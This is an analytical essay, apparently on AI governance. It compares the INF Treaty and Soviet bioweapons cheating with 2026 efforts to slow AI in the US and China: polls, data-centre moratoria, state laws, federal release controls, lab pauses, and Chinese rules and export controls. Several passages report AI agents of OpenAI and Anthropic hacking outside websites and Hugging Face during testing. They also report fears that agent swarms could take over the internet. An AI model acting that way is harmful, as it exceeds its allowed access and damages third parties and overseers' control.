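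For the first time in a US treaty, American inspectors could work on Soviet soil, and Soviet inspectors on American soil, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). They counted the missiles at the start, watched them being destroyed, and could visit listed sites at short notice for thirteen years. Each side also posted inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what came out.

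### Pressure without elections

Soviet voters could not have removed Gorbachev over the SS-20 missile, and officials had never consulted them about building it. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton cite Vitaly Kataev, a former Central Committee official, who said that three or four men responsible for defence and the arms industry decided to deploy the missile without expert advice, under pressure from design bureaus and factories. But several groups inside the system did press for limits, some of them for years.

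Soviet war plans assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that on a nuclear battlefield they would advance less than 50, and that most of them would die of radiation. The army's planners could not say so openly, because Party doctrine required that the Soviet Union win any war with capitalism.

Senior Soviet officers later drafted the plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, which Gorbachev announced in January 1986. They thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse. If the Americans accepted, Soviet superiority in conventional forces would count for more. Gorbachev took the plan seriously, and by accepting it he committed his generals to deep cuts that they had proposed partly for effect. Something very similar had happened to the Western governments that backed the zero option.

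Scientists had influence because Gorbachev listened to them. Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who had arranged the American seismic stations in Kazakhstan, and Roald Sagdeev, a space researcher, did not believe SDI could work. Their doubts helped Gorbachev stop treating it as a reason to block other arms agreements. Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist whom Gorbachev had recently freed from exile, publicly called for a separate missile treaty at a Moscow forum in early 1987. One American account credits that speech with breaking the deadlock, but Savranskaya and Blanton find that the internal papers point to others, above all Yakovlev.

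Cost was part of Gorbachev's reason for seeking arms control. He thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy, and his aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that the country could not revive without shedding the burden. The INF Treaty itself can't have saved much, because it covered few weapons and some of them were expensive to destroy. Gorbachev wanted it as a first step towards halving long-range arsenals and to calm relations with the West while he carried out reforms at home.

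Gorbachev also had opponents who could have blocked him. In April 1987 Shultz insisted that the treaty cover the Oka, a new missile the Soviet military was proud of. By the Soviet account, its range was only 400 kilometres, too short for the treaty. Gorbachev agreed while Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, was out of the room. Akhromeyev joined the meeting later, and the next day's newspapers made it look as if he had been there throughout. The defence minister, Sergey Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". Then a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov with someone more loyal. Officers who kept objecting were threatened with Party discipline. The military gave way about a week before the summit, and the Soviet Union eventually destroyed 239 of the missiles.

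Putnam's model fits Gorbachev's case surprisingly well. He needed marshals and Party officials to ratify an agreement, and he widened the range of agreements he could get approved (his "win-set") by hiding information and removing an opponent. Jimmy Carter could not have removed Senator Nunn to get SALT II ratified.

### Who deserves the credit

George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that his side had ignored the freeze campaign and that strength had brought peace. The best evidence for this view comes from Gorbachev, who in 1986 called the Pershing IIs a gun pressed to the Soviet temple and wrote in his memoirs that the INF Treaty had removed a pistol from his country's head. If the marchers had won in 1983, NATO would have had no new missiles to give up. Against Bush's view, Savranskaya and Blanton cite the former Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who thought Reagan's belligerence had backfired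 and made Soviet leaders less willing to compromise.

Wittner answers that protest changed the American position, which the official story treats as a given. Frightened allies demanded real negotiations. Congress funded only 50 of the 200 MX long-range missiles the administration wanted, and only in return for a serious arms-control policy. In other treaty fights, presidents had to promise senators more weapons to get an agreement. In 1984 Reagan's campaign strategist, Richard Wirthlin, considered fear of nuclear war a "huge vulnerability".

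Critics think Wittner makes the officials look too helpless. At a Wilson Center event, Stanley Riveles, a former arms-control official, argued that officials had wide freedom to act and could shape opinion themselves, and that the zero option was a ploy to win public support for deployment. He is probably right about the motive, but the ploy worked only because the public wanted zero missiles, which is also why the governments could not withdraw the offer.

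Using Russian archives and interviews, Evangelista (1999) finds in *Unarmed Forces* that foreign scientists and physicians at times played a crucial part in encouraging moderate rather than hard-line Soviet policies, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. His evidence concerns nuclear testing, strategic defence and conventional forces, so it bears on the INF Treaty mainly through SDI. Abrams (2001), reviewing *Unarmed Forces*, treats the claim that Reagan's hard line was decisive as conservative mythology. Foreign experts could only advise, however, and their advice became policy only when a leader was looking for it.

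The dates narrow the dispute a little. From 1981 to 1983, when the protests were at their height and NATO had not yet deployed its new missiles, Moscow rejected the zero option. In 1984 the missiles were in place, and Moscow refused to negotiate over them. It accepted the zero option only under Gorbachev, so neither the protests nor the missiles were enough by themselves. But the Pershings were already in Western Europe when Gorbachev took office, so nobody can know whether he would have scrapped the SS-20s in return for nothing. The protesters' influence is clearer in the treaty's terms and Kohl's retreat than in Moscow's decision to negotiate.

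### Why one treaty held and the other did not

Gorbachev's leadership can explain at most part of the difference. The germ-weapons programme continued under him even as he signed the INF Treaty. He received a memorandum about it in May 1990, and historians disagree about how much he knew before then. His government kept the INF Treaty, which had inspectors, but broke the ban on germ weapons, which had none.

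The cases differed in two other ways. In 1987 each side had weapons in the field that the other wanted gone, so each had something to lose if the deal collapsed. In 1972 the Americans had already ended their biological weapons programme, and Moscow could sign without getting anything new or giving anything up. The weapons also differed in how easily they could be inspected. A missile is large, has a known length and leaves its factory through a gate that inspectors can watch. A tank that grows bacteria for vaccine can also grow anthrax, and when American and British experts toured Biopreparat's sites in January 1991, their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and could claim that everything was for defence. Inspections would have made cheating harder under the 1972 treaty, but not nearly as hard as at Votkinsk.

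Leaders in a closed system still face pressure. Soviet leaders had budgets to balance, generals who doubted they could win a nuclear war, scientists who told them unwelcome facts and, in Gorbachev's case, reforms that depended on peace abroad. A closed system can even make a concession easier, since a leader who has decided on one can overrule opponents who could have blocked it in a senate.

The closed Soviet system removed the chance that someone at home would expose cheating, and the penalty for being caught. An American programme on Biopreparat's scale would have had to survive scrutiny from journalists, congressional committees and neighbours whose sheep had died. In the payoff game, Moscow faced almost no domestic penalty for racing in secret, and only foreign inspectors could raise it. Two countries can therefore reach an agreement when only one has a free protest movement, but outsiders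 need some way to do the checking that citizens of the other country can't.

Even good inspections can expire, as the INF Treaty's did in 2001 after thirteen years. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of breaking the treaty by developing a new intermediate-range missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in August 2019.

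## What is slowing AI in the United States?

Americans can oppose what their government or its companies are doing by fighting a building permit, putting a question on the ballot or voting a senator out, which Soviet citizens could not do in the 1970s. In 2026 Americans did all three over AI. Illinois also passed a law requiring audits of AI developers, California sued OpenAI, and more than a thousand employees of frontier AI labs asked the federal government to prepare to slow AI down.

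### What Americans tell pollsters

In a late September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly and about a quarter thought the pace was about right (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought the pace was too fast.

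*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his biggest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

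These answers suggest that racing ahead on AI does an American president some political harm at home, but they don't show how much. Voters can think AI is moving too fast and still choose a candidate based on other issues, such as grocery prices. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39 percent trusted neither party on the issue, and the Democrats led the Republicans by only 23 to 21, within the margin of error.

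### Towns against data centres

Data centres are buildings full of chips on which companies train and run AI models. The industry measures them by the electricity they draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). A large nuclear reactor produces roughly one gigawatt. People who live nearby worry about water, electricity supplies, noise and land use.

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to *Q1 2026* (2026), a study by Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes. In the second quarter, opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to the group's next study, as reported in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Legislators in 14 states, from both parties, proposed statewide moratoria. Maine's failed by one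 vote in its House of Representatives.

In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a moratorium on the largest new data centres (Zafar, 2026, *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*). By September, states and cities were also adopting pauses before any developer had proposed a site, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

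The effect on construction has been much smaller than one would expect from these numbers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data-centre industries, reviewed the affected projects one by one. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports its October results. More than 300 local moratoria covered areas where developers planned about 21 GW of capacity, but SemiAnalysis expected only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, to be late. It expected 38 GW to come online in 2027.

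Most of the moratoria didn't apply to the relevant site or permit, or were due to expire before the developer needed approval. The two sets of figures also measure different things. Data Center Watch adds up the value of every project that opponents blocked or delayed, including those that may go ahead later or in another county, while SemiAnalysis estimates how much computing capacity will arrive late.

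State governments can do more than towns, and Texas matters most because SemiAnalysis expects it to supply nearly 30 percent of the capacity the country adds in 2028. In August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican running for re-election, ordered an audit of the projects waiting to connect to the Texas grid. On 21 September he extended the pause on these projects to environmental permits (Cobler 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). But two campaign groups counted 35 permitting actions by regulators in the weeks after he ordered a moratorium (Baddour 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). By 18 November, two weeks after the election, regulators had resumed reviewing permits (Scripps News 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

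The Texas freeze on environmental permits lasted about two months and looks more like a campaign measure than a lasting policy, but it could return. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had promised a moratorium until the legislature passed new rules, and her party swept Texas, according to the headline of *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Oregon has frozen air and water permits until July 2027.

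If opposition does slow construction, the slowdown will probably appear in 2028. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, SemiAnalysis, 2026) found that in the 20 states adding the most capacity in 2027, companies were already building about three-quarters of it. The paper expects 62 GW nationally for 2028, and construction has not started on most of it. Before the election, it estimated that if every candidate for governor who wanted a pause won, about 30 GW of the 2028 total would be in states that might stop issuing permits. The amount delayed would depend on which permits each project still needed.

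### The November elections

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and backed restrictions or bans in 40 of the votes. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 of the measures in Ohio. Four Ohio communities, including Defiance, banned data centres that use more than 25 MW, and five others, including Piqua, banned all data centres. A 25 MW limit rules out the campuses that AI companies want, since the three late projects in SemiAnalysis's audit average more than 750 MW.

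The measures appeared on the ballot mostly where people already cared about the issue, so the 40 out of 41 result probably overstates national support for them. A better guide, though only for Ohio, is an October poll by Bowling Green State University, which found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data-centre construction.

In ten of the states where SemiAnalysis expects the most data center construction in 2028, nine of the 20 main-party nominees for governor wanted to pause construction. The other 11 wanted conditions, such as making developers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Each party was split about evenly between the two positions. In Ohio's Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him.

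*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voter anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. That anger may have helped them in Ohio, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and the AP-NORC poll had found hardly any Democratic advantage on AI. The local measures are firmer evidence of what voters think because they were only about data centres.

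AI companies and investors spent heavily to prevent this sort of result, mainly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million, of which about $170 million came from crypto groups and roughly $80 million from AI groups. In competitive races, most of the combined money backed losing candidates.

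AI money went to both sides of the regulation debate. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, published by The Intercept, Sledge (2026) found from campaign records that the two leading networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Much of Leading the Future's money came from investors in OpenAI and one of the company's executives, while Public First wants more regulation. The two networks spent $21.3 million of the total on one Democratic primary in New York, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI safety bill. Bores lost in June and told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI.

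By the autumn Leading the Future had become cautious. By late October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in its accounts. Its biggest bet lost in South Carolina, and so did most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat who wants tighter rules, said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". The new Congress can hold hearings, but it would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to pass a law that slows AI.

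### What state laws require

Three states have laws aimed at the companies that train the most capable models. The Paypers, a trade news site, describes California's and New York's in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

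The Illinois law, SB 315, goes furthest. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws are binding, but none of the duties described here limits how fast a company may train a model or how capable the model may be. The New York fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. No one seems to have measured whether SB 53 has delayed anything in its first year. It mainly produces information that regulators and the public can use and that foreign governments can presumably read too.

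Washington has tried to override laws like these. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too strict. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York has opened registration for the developers its law will cover. Since a Republican Congress refused to override state AI laws, a Democratic one is unlikely to do so for Trump.

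States can also sue. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. So far the suit restricts nothing. If California wins, weak safeguards could become expensive for every laboratory, even during tests of unreleased models, when this attack happened. That might slow frontier development more than the disclosure laws do, but such cases usually take years.

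### The federal approval process

The Trump administration opposes slowing AI. "We can't pause," the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September, because "the Chinese won't pause." Yet the federal government has done more than any state to hold back the release of American models.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for frontier models. The administration had not published the framework by September, when the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called it a secret licensing system in practice. The think tank says the government applied export controls to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

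Participation is less voluntary than it sounds, because companies know the government can use export controls against any that refuse. Because the text is secret, outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether the government applies the same standard to every company. Members of Congress have demanded that the administration publish the text, and campaigners have sued to force its release.

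The framework seems to restrict only release, and it exempts Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Center for American Progress points out that Chinese models therefore face fewer federal restrictions in the United States than American ones do. In September the think tank thought this change of approach might make talks with Beijing easier, because it showed that Washington was willing to act.

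The framework also doesn't fit the idea that public pressure makes a government hold back. It came from officials alarmed at what the models could do, and the public couldn't read it. Trump could end it without a vote if he decided that the danger had passed or that China was catching up.

### Pressure from inside the industry

The employees' letter of July 2026, eventually signed by nearly 1,400 people, called for government support in building the tools to pace AI development, but not for a slowdown itself. Its signers thought companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would bring serious risks. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, which has no legal force.

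The letter also left "pacing" undefined. IFP proposes that the government set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and, when a company crosses one, give it incentives to move staff and chips into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. Under that definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP proposes this partly because, if the risks materialise and the government has no plan, it expects the public to demand cruder measures, such as a broad ban on data centres, which would also hold back the use of AI to solve other problems.

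In July, OpenAI and Anthropic paused the training of new models after disclosing that their internal models had hacked outside websites. Both largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, and neither committed to a longer slowdown.

In his first essay, published in September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research.

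*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists the requirements for a plan to slow AI. The industry would have to agree on what counts as pacing, which could mean limiting capabilities, computing power or how companies divide resources between research and customers. It would also need a way to check compliance, and the science of doing that is young. The government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination and then stop any company from breaking the agreement.

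None of those conditions held in September. Trump was not interested, Congress seemed unlikely to act in time, and some frontier companies did not support the idea. The president might also be able to use antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, to block an agreement between the companies.

In his November essay, Amodei outlined federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader pacing of frontier development. The last two are still only proposals, but they would limit development directly, which none of the state laws does.

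Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models do what their developers intend). No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research.

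The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably so small because other companies keep training and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research. Six weeks is also much shorter than the year or two that Amodei said would make a real difference.

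Some critics see self-interest in Amodei's proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's fears are real but thinks they come second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf argues that every proposal in the September essay would help the company, for instance by forcing competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already did. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

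Karpf particularly distrusts the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. An evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He would prefer that existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, hold companies liable for the harm their products do.

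The November delay weakens part of this criticism, since Anthropic held back its own training run without waiting for its competitors. But a delay that sets progress back only a few days doesn't show much sacrifice. Karpf's point about evaluators is stronger. If the company can dismiss its evaluators, the public, its competitors and foreign governments all have reason to doubt what the evaluators report.

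### Which brakes reach frontier development

| Brake | What it mainly limits | Who can lift it | Effect on frontier training so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local and state data-centre bans | Construction | Councils, voters, governors | Little, possibly more from 2028 |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Secrecy about safety | State legislatures, courts, Congress | None measured |
| Federal approval process | Release of models | The president | None apparent |
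| California's suit against OpenAI | Nothing yet | A court, or a settlement | None |
| Company pauses | Training | The company | Weeks at individual companies, perhaps days overall |

The measures with the most public support do the least to slow frontier AI development. Voters have acted most decisively against data center construction, but a shortage of data centers would affect AI labs only after a year or more. Even then, a company short of chips can serve fewer customers and keep training, so a construction ban might slow deployment first. Construction freezes could still slow frontier development if they spread and last, because experiments and training runs also need chips.

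Only the companies themselves have demonstrably delayed frontier training, and they can resume whenever they like. The most important political constraint may eventually be a federal speed limit like the one Amodei proposes. The polls and the November results make such a limit more plausible than it was a year ago, but Trump would have to sign it into law.

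## What is slowing AI in China?

The Chinese government both promotes AI and writes nearly all the rules that restrict it, so each rule has to fit an official policy of speeding up AI development. In the United States, by contrast, the people trying to slow AI mostly work against the federal government.

### The push to use AI everywhere

The State Council's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 is still the basis of China's AI policy. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes how, once Beijing calls a technology strategic, central and local governments, companies, banks and research institutes all move in the same direction, encouraged by subsidies, state-backed loans, government purchases and research money. In 2025 Xi Jinping urged the government to mobilise national resources to apply AI faster across the economy. That August the State Council's "AI Plus"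 plan set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

Regulation has grown along with this push. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) covers a report which found that China had moved from concentrating on the technology itself to combining practical use with comprehensive regulation. The two aims are compatible, because officials who want schools and hospitals to adopt AI have good reason to prevent scandals that would put people off it.

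### Permission to release a model

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, decides which generative AI services companies can offer to the Chinese public. Companies must register with it, and developers of large language models must go through a security assessment, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Sheehan writes that in the early rules, regulators wanted to keep AI from disrupting their existing controls over what people read online. Chinese law still requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and testers have found that the main Chinese models avoid or limit discussion of subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan.

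These checks apply to release, so they hardly affect frontier development. They may delay a small company slightly, but Sheehan's judgement that Chinese regulation didn't dramatically slow innovation seems right, given how many strong models Chinese companies have released under it.

China's system for approving AI models might matter more if Beijing changed its purpose. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks officials could easily adapt it to hold back models for safety reasons (MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*). Beijing already has officials whose job is to approve or refuse models, whereas Washington had to improvise with export controls when it wanted to delay Anthropic's models.

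China also requires companies to label AI-generated content. This year the CAC penalised apps including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also names labelling as one of the main causes of tougher enforcement. The penalties show that Beijing enforces its rules, but labelling costs companies little and doesn't restrict what a model can do.

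### Companion chatbots and agents

The strictest limits on a single product apply to companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final regulation on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. It bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors and requires a parent's consent for users under 14. According to a University of Cologne blog, services must also remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and they can't make leaving difficult. The blog also describes a security assessment that providers must carry out at launch, after major technical changes, and on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones.

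The regulation became milder between the draft and the final text. The draft covered all human-like AI, but the final version covers only services that offer continuous emotional interaction. The draft also required a person to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal, while the final version requires the company to help and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the research group Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, regulators removed requirements that industry would have struggled to meet at scale. Companies can therefore influence Chinese rules, even though they rarely oppose them in public.

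China has mostly issued advice on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. A standards body called TC260 has published a 90-page report that describes 11 security threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The report followed a series of hurried official warnings about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular early in 2026. In September the authorities released version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which Mills says covers agents and open-source models. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the previous version was not binding. Its advice on development included making sure that developers can return a model to an earlier version, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

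In April the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued binding rules requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. A committee could in principle stop a dangerous training run, but the company appoints the committee or pays a service centre to do the review. Karpf's objection to Anthropic's embedded evaluators applies here too. Nobody can judge the rules' effect until standards bodies write the detailed procedures.

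China seems some way from passing a general AI law. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have drafted one, but two articles in state media in April argued that it was too early for a single national law because the technology was changing so quickly. In November officials were preparing safety standards that would cover AI from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated news summary. The reports gave no timetable. If the standards became compulsory, they could regulate frontier development more directly than any of China's current rules.

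### Workers

Wang reports that a Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not legally fire a man on the grounds that AI had taken his job. Commentators widely discussed the case as an example of balancing innovation with labour protection. The ruling makes it more expensive to replace existing staff, although one court's decision doesn't formally bind others in China. The ruling doesn't protect graduates whom companies never hire because AI can do the work.

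Officials have worried about young people's job prospects for years. In 2023, after youth unemployment passed 21 percent, the National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing the rate for several months. In November 2026, officials said they would monitor how AI affects jobs and protect workers it displaces, according to AiSeek.

Unemployment may be the domestic pressure most likely to change Chinese policy, because the Party fears unrest. But the obvious remedies, limits on dismissals or slower adoption in some industries, affect the deployment of AI rather than its development, so they would reassure American military leaders less than American labor advocates.

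### Will the best models stay in China?

Many leading Chinese companies publish their models as open weights. In July Reuters reported that the authorities had talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). MacCarthy wrote that month that China was already moving towards keeping its most capable models closed.

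In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Beijing has not decided whether to restrict them. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi encouraged open source but also called for security and "controllability". Webster reasons that the government could have stopped the release of models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, so officials must have found the risk acceptable. He thinks AI-assisted cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, since the state already monitors the platforms where dissidents would have to organise. Some developers already seem more cautious. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* this autumn mention a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and curbs on offensive cyber uses of Kimi.

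On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, and of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

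Other models would need permission under the draft. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a Chinese magazine article by Rong Zhihui (荣智慧), the draft restricts a model's core technology if its training took at least 10^26 calculations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable. California's SB 53 uses the same number of calculations to define a frontier model, so officials in the two countries already use the same measure, though for different purposes.

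The draft controls have large exemptions. People abroad could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the controls would not cover technology that is already public. Rong expects the draft to have no real effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten, because its developer has published the weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceeds the parameter threshold and, as a closed model, does not qualify for the public-technology exemption. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing.

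While the ministries consulted on the draft, exporters had to register certain transfers. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with state television, cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration took them at most six days. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the flow of models but was not doing so.

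The case of Manus, a Chinese company known for its AI agent, shows how far Beijing will go to keep AI technology. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and that December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. The government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus confirmed in August that the deal was off.

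None of this slows training inside China. Keeping engineers and unreleased models at home might even speed it up. Foreign companies that build products on Chinese models would be the most likely to notice a real cut-off.

### American chip controls

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are probably the biggest constraint on Chinese frontier AI development. Reuters reports that they have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. Webster adds that the chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve their users while training the next model.

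U.S. chip export controls slow AI development in China without giving Xi any domestic reason to accept limits on it. They may make limits harder to defend domestically, because a cap on training would look like another American restriction. Chinese companies are also unlikely to welcome a voluntary slowdown when they believe Washington is already slowing them down.

### Who can press and who can block

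An AI agreement with Washington would need the cooperation of several powerful Chinese institutions. The Cyberspace Administration of China controls online content. The industry ministry handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission directs planning and investment. The police and the Ministry of State Security deal with cybercrime and intelligence, and the army has its own channels for finding useful commercial AI. Asia Society finds that no body both specialises in judging the risks of frontier models and has authority over all the others.

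The foreign ministry may lead the talks, but it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct institutions such as the army and the security services. If they failed to carry out something the ministry had agreed to, the result would be what Putnam calls involuntary defection.

Xi has also divided responsibility for AI among his senior colleagues. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, sits on the Party commission above the CAC, the internet regulator, and helps oversee national security. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, handles economic planning and science. Asia Society thinks the CAC's warnings about AI would reach the top quickly through Cai. Ding's side of the government has more to gain from growth.

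Wang expects Beijing to arrive at the talks with a more unified position than Washington, while Asia Society calls the Chinese system "fragmented by design". Both could be right, because Chinese ministries argue mostly in private and then present one position in public. This makes it hard for a Chinese negotiator to use the tactic Schelling described, citing domestic opposition as a reason not to concede. An American negotiator can point to the 67 senators needed to approve a treaty, but if a Chinese official says the army objects, the Americans can't check whether it does.

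Political scientists disagree about how much autocrats have to fear at home. Jessica Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that most autocrats answer to senior insiders who can punish them for backing down in a crisis, so foreign governments can take their threats seriously. She did not expect this to hold where one person has the power. China's collective leadership before Xi fitted the first case fairly well, but Xi abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and has purged senior generals. He can probably make larger concessions than his predecessors could, but fewer people could make him keep a promise.

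In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, Jessica Chen Weiss (2013) argues that Beijing shows resolve when it allows a protest, because the crowd might turn on the government, and that stopping one makes compromise easier. The government allowed anti-American protests in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter jet. Beijing could use anger about AI in the same way if it wanted to show that public opinion limited its choices. However, the anger it has allowed was nationalist, and nationalists would be more likely to demand that China win the AI race than that it slow down.

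Chinese scientists may be the most promising source of pressure for restraint. The computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin have signed statements with Western colleagues on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. None of them has formal authority, so, like the physicists who advised Gorbachev, they need a leader who wants to listen.

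### What a quiet public means

In a KPMG survey of 47 countries that Wang cites, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. A reader could take this as evidence that Xi faces almost no pressure to slow AI development.

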